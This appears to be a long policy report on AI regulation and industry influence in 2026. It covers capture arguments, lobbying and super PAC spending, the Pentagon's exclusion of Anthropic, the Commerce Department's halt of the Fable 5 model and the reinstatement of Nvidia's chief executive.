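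Bullock made that complaint the same day. He liked the essay but wrote that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the only federal bill it had supported was its own October draft, which lacked the strong measures Amodei was now recommending. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him predicting that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety bills in practice. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed a fair test, in which someone writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports that bill.

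### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". His argument, as reported in *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), is about fixed costs. An audit costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, especially if it sells a single family of models, but a business that runs dozens of small custom models would have to pay repeatedly. His argument is close to George Stigler's account of regulation as a barrier against new competitors.

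Sacks had made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that they could slow frontier AI development by slowing down themselves, and that they should "stop pretending" to need anyone's permission. If they refused to slow down without the regulation they preferred, he would take that as a sign that regulation had been their aim all along.

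The September argument is weaker now because both companies have since slowed down without a law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. But a voluntary pause doesn't bind rivals, and the company can end it at any time. Amodei answers Sacks that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He is open there about the commercial interest involved, since a cautious company gains if its competitors have to be cautious too.

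The fixed-cost argument depends on which companies a law would cover. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework from June covers only developers that have very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. Most start-ups and nearly all businesses with small custom models would be exempt. If Congress used those thresholds, Sacks's main example would not apply. A fast-growing challenger would still face the costs as it crossed the thresholds, and it would have less revenue to pay them than Anthropic does now.

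VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about the smaller models that exemptions would leave out, particularly ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress extended the rules to those models, it would cover more of the danger but also make Sacks's cost argument much stronger.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* alleges that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has personal and funding ties to Anthropic's leadership. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't show that any tie affected an evaluation. Still, a law that gave private evaluators power over a developer's rivals would need strict rules on the evaluators' independence.

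Sacks's charge meets only the first condition of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. He names a public interest in competition and the survival of small firms. But Congress has enacted none of Amodei's proposals, so there is no policy change for the companies to have caused. The charge therefore fails as a description of the present, though it may still be a reasonable warning about a future law. Whether that law met the test would depend on its thresholds and on how newer developers fared under it.

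Anthropic's October draft is a more plausible case of regulatory capture than the November essay. It would have given the government less power over Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act, and the company was promoting it to lawmakers. If the public interest requires a government that can act quickly against a dangerous model, the draft worked against that interest, though anyone who distrusts the president may dispute the premise. Anthropic has not succeeded so far, because the House bill moved in the opposite direction within weeks.

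Some safety researchers fear a different kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak to stop anything. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators do not know how to tell reliably which models will become dangerous, so a testing regime could give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carried on as before. The same statute could also have the fault Sacks fears, which is that only large companies can afford to comply.

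Arguments about motive are unlikely to settle these questions, because motives are harder to check than the text of a bill or a company's public position on it. When the critic Nathan Calvin listed decisions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's stated mission, Amodei replied with a list of costly ones, including its support for SB 53 and for export controls. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, reports that Amodei conceded that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive behind each item.

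### What Congress has done since

Congress had not passed an AI safety law by 4 December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes several bills and drafts, with no agreement on which core ideas to keep or whether federal rules should preempt state ones. Some legislators want mandatory audits and incident reports, and others want developers to keep a working "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently.

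In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a proposal on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Democrat Maria Cantwell published an outline in October. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework would help only if it preempted state law. A Democratic majority makes preemption harder to pass, but a strict law without preemption is also harder to enact because Trump is hostile to anything that might slow the industry.

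Restrictions on chip exports have a better chance of passing quickly. Amodei and OpenAI both support three bills that negotiators may attach to the annual defence bill, which has to pass before the end of the year. The Chip Security Act would require closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, the MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would limit chip sales to China. The Business Times describes the last of these as an 18-month ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that permanently bans sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favour including chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

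AI companies want opposite things on chip exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying to sell H200 chips to China, and in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved customers buy them. If Congress now tightens the rules, Anthropic and OpenAI will have got what they asked for at Nvidia's expense. But members of both parties have their own reasons for demanding stricter controls, so a vote for the chip provisions would not show that the developers' request made the difference.

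## Lobbying, election spending and studies of industry influence

Lobbying reports and campaign-finance records show what companies spent to pursue the laws they wanted, but not how much that spending changed policy, though commentators often treat the sums as a measure of power. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, for example, says that recent changes in national AI policy "mirrored the interests" of the biggest spenders. One of its examples is Nvidia, which raised its lobbying budget from about $640,000 to $4.9 million. The Trump administration later approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but it claimed a quarter of the revenue for the government, which gave it a reason to approve them apart from lobbying.

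### Federal lobbying by quarter

Companies that lobby the federal government have to file a quarterly report listing the subjects they raised, the offices they contacted and their total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

The third-quarter 2026 totals for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which cites their filings. Meta's total comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Most of the figures below for earlier quarters come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's second-quarter figure is from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Its first-quarter total must have been below $2 million,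 because UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Nvidia first passed that level in the third quarter.

| Company | Q1 2026 ($ million) | Q2 2026 ($ million) | Q3 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | under 2 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Anthropic spent $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024, according to filings listed by Legilist, so its quarterly spending has grown about twentyfold in two and a half years. Meta still spends far more, but its lobbyists also work on privacy, children's online safety and energy, and its filing does not divide the total by subject. Anthropic (2026) also reported its $1.56 million for the first quarter as a single figure, which covers AI legislation, export controls, military procurement, health care and the Census Bureau's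 budget. Outsiders can't tell how much of it went on safety law.

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own totals add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting rules, because Nvidia uses a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare with each other, but they can't explain why the same three filings would give two different sums.

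More likely, the watchdog added the reports that outside lobbying firms file about the same clients. Infobae's running total for Nvidia in 2026 is $6.04 million, more than Nvidia's own three filings can account for. If so, the $7.5 million probably counts some money twice, because a company with in-house lobbyists has to include outside firms' fees in its own report. The lower figure is therefore safer to use. Spending rose from the second quarter by 23 percent on the watchdog's count and by about 31 percent on the companies' own.

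Both totals understate spending on influence, because federal reports leave out campaign donations, grants to think tanks and most lobbying of state governments, and trade associations file separately. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in spending in the first quarter by 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Six of those companies together employed 307 lobbyists, slightly more than one for every two members of Congress.

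AI companies also face organised opponents. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright from AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. AI lobbying now extends well beyond the technology industry. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, counted 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

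It is also hard to infer influence from increases in spending because companies lobby harder when they are in trouble. Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and its filing lists the disputed subjects. Someone who compared only spending and outcomes that quarter might wrongly conclude that lobbying makes governments hostile.

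### Anthropic's lobbying as a share of its revenue

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in the registration document for its stock-market listing. Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter alone. (Companies that file such documents usually have their full-year accounts audited, but not their figures for part of a year.) In the same quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying:

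$1.97 million ÷ $11,560 million ≈ 0.017 percent

That is about $1 for every $5,900 of revenue. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying and took in about $4.73 billion, so the share was 0.033 percent. It almost halved in three months even though lobbying spending rose by 26 percent. The share mostly reflects how fast Anthropic's sales are growing, which isn't particularly relevant to a senator deciding whether to meet its lobbyists.

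In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. One possible answer is that the money doesn't buy much influence. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of campaign donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so the donations a legislator receives can match their votes without either causing the other.

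But even a tiny effect can be worth paying for. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated that lobbying on federal energy bills in 2007 and 2008 changed a bill's chance of passing only very slightly, but that the average return on lobbying spending was over 130 percent because the bills were worth so much to the companies. Her estimates depend on a model of how firms decide what to spend.

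The same reasoning applies to Anthropic. At its second-quarter rate, the company takes in about $46 billion a year and spends about $8 million on federal lobbying. Suppose a proposed rule would cost it 1 percent of revenue, or $460 million a year. The lobbying budget would pay for itself within a year even if it lowered the chance of that rule by only two percentage points. Nobody could detect a change that small by studying one bill.

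Campaign donations also help people get meetings with officials, and the evidence for this is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns (*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, 2016). The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

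*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Anthropic's filing for early 2026 lists one lobbyist who was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another who was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

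*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, is the largest study of who wins lobbying contests in Washington. They followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on, each for up to four years. The better-funded side won only slightly more often than the other, partly because rich and poor groups were often in the same coalition. On most issues, policy did not change. The researchers warn that existing policy reflects earlier contests, which wealthy groups may have won.

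Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that AI companies had resoundingly lost their fight to stop state laws but that very little else had changed in regulation. She attributes the soft federal approach to the companies' lobbying, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). She may be right, but the absence of a federal statute is weak evidence of what the lobbyists achieved, because new federal rules usually fail whoever lobbies against them, and this president was hostile to AI regulation anyway.

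Some of the most effective influence is also very cheap, like the letter that got Anthropic its changes to SB 1047.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Much more AI money went to elections than to lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state law. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

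In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, which wants stricter AI rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the company's money went to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections. If so, Bloomberg Government's headline is misleading. The condition may matter less than it appears to, though, since a network with its other costs covered can put more of its unrestricted money into campaigns. Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

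Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won (85 percent). Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won (59 percent). These totals come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. The win rates are very weak evidence of which network was more effective.

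Leading the Future gave much of its general-election money to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been in seats that their party wins 19 times out of 20, about 38 of them would have won without its help. Sledge found from federal records that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The money could therefore have changed the outcome of only a few races.

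The national swing to the Democrats also affected the results. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, whatever their views on AI, so a network's success rate depends partly on how many Democrats it backed. The rates also leave out campaigns against a candidate, including Leading the Future's most expensive one.

Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee a vote for the donor's position. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, says he wants "federal guardrails". The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

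### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

The most expensive election contest over AI in 2026 was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher despite Public First's larger spending. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

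Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about influencing other legislators. Sledge compares it with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If the threat works, legislators avoid the subject and the super PAC never has to spend the money. A count of election wins can't measure how many bills go unsponsored as a result.

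The attack also mobilised donors who care about AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with Public First's help.

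Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general-election race. Graham lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The industry's support may have made that attack more convincing. But Andrews also benefited from the national swing and from anger about data centres, and we can't tell from a single race how much each factor mattered.

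Research on campaign spending gives some reason to think the money mattered more in New York. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. They found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections, where most voters follow their party. Voters can't do that in primaries, so campaigns have more chance of persuading them.

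Another problem is that strong candidates attract money, which makes their spending look more effective than it is. Steven Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) addressed this by comparing House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. It found that an extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. No such comparison exists for Bores, so although $15 million wasn't enough to win his race, we can't tell how he would have done if both networks had spent nothing.

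### Why the election totals differ

Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million, but a tracker run by the writer Molly White shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker leaves out races for state office, such as the one in Florida. Public First's own figure may also include costs other than direct spending on candidates, though Bloomberg gives no breakdown. The $79 million is therefore the better measure of spending on congressional races, and the $117 million is closer to what the two networks say they spent overall.

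Sledge's figure of $50.7 million covers only the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race. Stan's numbers for that race total about $23 million; the difference is probably because Public First's share is an estimate. For Graham, Bloomberg reports more than $4.1 million and Stan reports $4.8 million. These figures are consistent if Bloomberg missed some late spending or one of the committees involved.

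News stories have also reported budgets of about $100 million, $125 million and $140 million for Leading the Future. These figures were for opening funds, plans and pledges, and the network had just over $20 million unspent after the election. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the midterms, so spending on AI regulation was a small part of even the technology industry's election money.

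The network opposing strict AI regulation needs fewer Senate allies than the one supporting it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that a bill on AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so supporters of a strict law may need up to four Republicans, while opponents need only 41 senators to block it. Leading the Future could therefore lose most of the contested races and still stop the bill. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects legislators to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending, which would make it harder to find 41 senators to oppose the bill.

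### Two studies of regulatory capture

Some researchers have tried to study industry influence without relying on spending data. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture of American AI policy would look like, which companies were influencing the policy and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

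The researchers sorted the answers into channels of influence and counted how many interviews mentioned each one:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct persuasion |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what officials learn about the technology |
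| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious companies |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |

Campaign donations are not among the six. Leading the Future did not exist then, so the experts would probably give donations more weight today. But agenda-setting and information management cost little and leave few financial records, so a study based on spending would miss most of both.

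The numbers show how many experts raised a subject, not how often companies use a channel of influence or how well it works. An expert who didn't mention the media may have been thinking about something else. Specialists also tend to read the same reports and talk to each other, so 15 similar answers from 17 of them are not 15 independent observations. The interviews are most useful as a list of possible channels for others to test.

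*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) counted reported cases. The researchers reviewed earlier studies and media reports and classified 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories. They then read 100 news articles and marked by hand each mechanism they found, along with any argument used to justify it. They found 249 instances, about two and a half per article.

The two most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", the study's term for violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires freeing companies from it.

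The 249 instances show that journalists have reported many methods of influence, and that the same few justifications accompany them. The sample can't include negotiations that no reporter heard about or rules that companies never tried to influence, so it can't be used to calculate what share of AI policy the industry has captured. A scandal can also appear in several articles, so more press attention would raise the count even if companies behaved as before.

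The categories are also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a shift in policy. A company that breaks copyright law harms someone, but it hasn't necessarily changed the law. An executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may believe it and may sometimes be right. A classification based partly on media reports would also be expected to fit news articles well. A harder test would start with a random sample of bills and agency decisions, as Baumgartner's team did, and look for the same mechanisms in cases where companies lost.

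### Capture as an argument against regulation

Most of Wei's experts feared that companies would get too little regulation. Andreessen made the opposite accusation in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists sincerely wanted American bans on alcohol, and bootleggers made money from them. Andreessen argued that in AI, people with sincere fears about safety give cover to chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

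The argument is reasonable as a warning, like Sacks's charge against Amodei. But Carpenter and Moss worry that people are too quick to conclude that an industry has captured its regulator, and then treat capture as an argument against regulation in general. On that reasoning, every agency ends up serving its industry, so it is best to have no agency, and nobody has to examine whether a particular rule would work. The leaked draft of Trump's executive order used the accusation of capture this way against state AI laws.

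The accusation of financial self-interest also applies to people who make it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and he gave $25 million to a network that campaigns for light regulation. A financial interest is not enough to discredit either support for a rule or opposition to it, because a law can make someone rich and still protect the public.

Critics who mainly worry that a bill would protect incumbents have many alternatives to dropping it. Congress could exempt small developers, bar evaluators from taking money from the companies they test, or make the law expire after a few years. Wei and his colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI research, so that officials depend less on what companies tell them. Leading the Future wants a national rulebook, so it does not oppose every federal law. Its supporters may be guarding against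 regulatory capture or against regulation itself, depending on what they would let that rulebook require of the largest developers.

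## Confrontations and bargains between governments and developers

Companies spend on lobbying and elections to change rules for a whole industry. In 2026 the US government dealt with AI companies one at a time, through contract terms, an export order, a signed pledge and pressure on a board of directors. These episodes are better evidence of power than spending totals, because each side wanted something specific from the other and the public record usually shows who got what they wanted.

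### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

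Trump and Hegseth then announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made this formal on 3 March by determining that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". His department set a 180-day limit for removing the company's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under that law, ruling that a company that enforces its contract in good faith is not an adversary committing sabotage. It also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The department's attempts to agree a contract with Anthropic immediately after the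 designation helped the company's case, as did officials' later discussions about using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

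On 25 September the same judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company may have had "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026) but held that its motive was irrelevant under this law.

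The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk", since the statutes define it differently. They are harder to reconcile on why the government excluded Anthropic. The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that only the contract dispute had led to the exclusion, reasoning in part that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years.

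Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it in the statute. The National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could exclude an ordinary software supplier for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one too.

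Neither side has given way so far. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms but could not make it accept them, so the company kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full contract in one year, it would have made up only about 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the early-2026 rate. The company may lose more indirectly, because some contractors will probably drop Claude altogether rather than work out which uses the ban covers. But the judges noted that Anthropic had reportedly been valued at more than $900 billion since the exclusion, and their ruling leaves the rest of the federal government free to buy from the company.

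### The halt of Fable 5

Anthropic complied within hours with a US government order to restrict access to Fable 5. It had released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of security partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

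Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Using one to control access to a model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

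The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to all foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

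Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the same rules do not count sharing a finished program as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the order's legal framework at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. But he also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

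The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor and already known software flaws.

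Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says all of them could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a claim it wanted to disprove, but if the results are right, the bypass was a poor reason to stop this model and leave the others on sale.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard. It said some of these promises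 were existing work and others were new proposals, so they can't all count as concessions made in exchange for Fable's return.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No American statute requires developers to obtain such approval.

Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with Commerce over the export order, leaving another company, Legion Legaltech, to challenge the order in court. Anthropic probably negotiated because the order had cut off all of Fable's customers, whereas the Pentagon was only one customer, and even a successful lawsuit might have taken months. This fits Culpepper's point about the bank rescues, that the side that would lose less without an agreement has more power. Officials also had a reason to settle quickly,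 because a long ban, Rozenshtein thought, could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### A pledge in Washington, requests from Brussels

In mid-September Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for more government oversight of AI. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September all three executives signed the White House Accord with Trump, as did the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories agreed mainly to voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

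The accord has no legal force, so a regulator can't fine a company for ignoring it. That suited Trump, who prefers "self-policing", much more than it did the executives who had asked for binding rules. A company might still hesitate to break the accord openly, because the administration also controls export licences and government contracts. If the president used those powers to punish a breach, the accord would become enforceable in practice, but only against companies he chose to target.

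The European Commission's first requests to developers for information, in August, were much less dramatic. The Commission used powers that the European Parliament and the member states had created specifically for general-purpose models. The requests show that the Commission can start a formal inquiry, but they don't yet show that it can make a developer change a model.

In the Fable episode, European customers lost the model in June because of an American order in which no European institution had a say. The Commission can now restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but its enforcement powers don't let it make a developer supply one, however well staffed it is.

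### Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia makes chips and is not a developer in the sense used here, but most developers need its products. Lau and colleagues report that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government denied that she was a spy. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to the company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

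Between those dates Trump campaigned for Huang's return. The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that he argued for it at a press conference on 20 November, then sent senior officials to persuade the directors over the weekend. Semafor reported that he also dialled into the board meeting, though Trump did not confirm this. He told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do." Deutschlandfunk's *Huang weist Darstellung der Einflussnahme durch Trump zurück* (2026) reports that Huang disputes that account.

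A president has no legal power to choose a private company's chief executive, but Trump could assure Nvidia's directors that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, and he says they wanted that assurance. Such an assurance is valuable to a company that needs export licences and is already dealing with government investigations. Nvidia confirmed that its board had received input from senior officials but did not disclose what they said.

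The directors also had a financial reason to change their minds. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and its shares rose about 31 percent on the day it announced his return. But much of the fall had presumably happened by 17 November, when the board still ruled him out, so Trump's campaign probably made a difference, though nobody outside the board can say how much.

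It is also unclear who held the power in this case. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Huang lobbied hard against the ban and met Trump in the Oval Office that July, and that the administration reversed its policy within days. Officials tied the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, so Huang's lobbying may not fully explain it. Still, in 2026 the president was using his influence over a company to help an executive who had spent years building influence over him.

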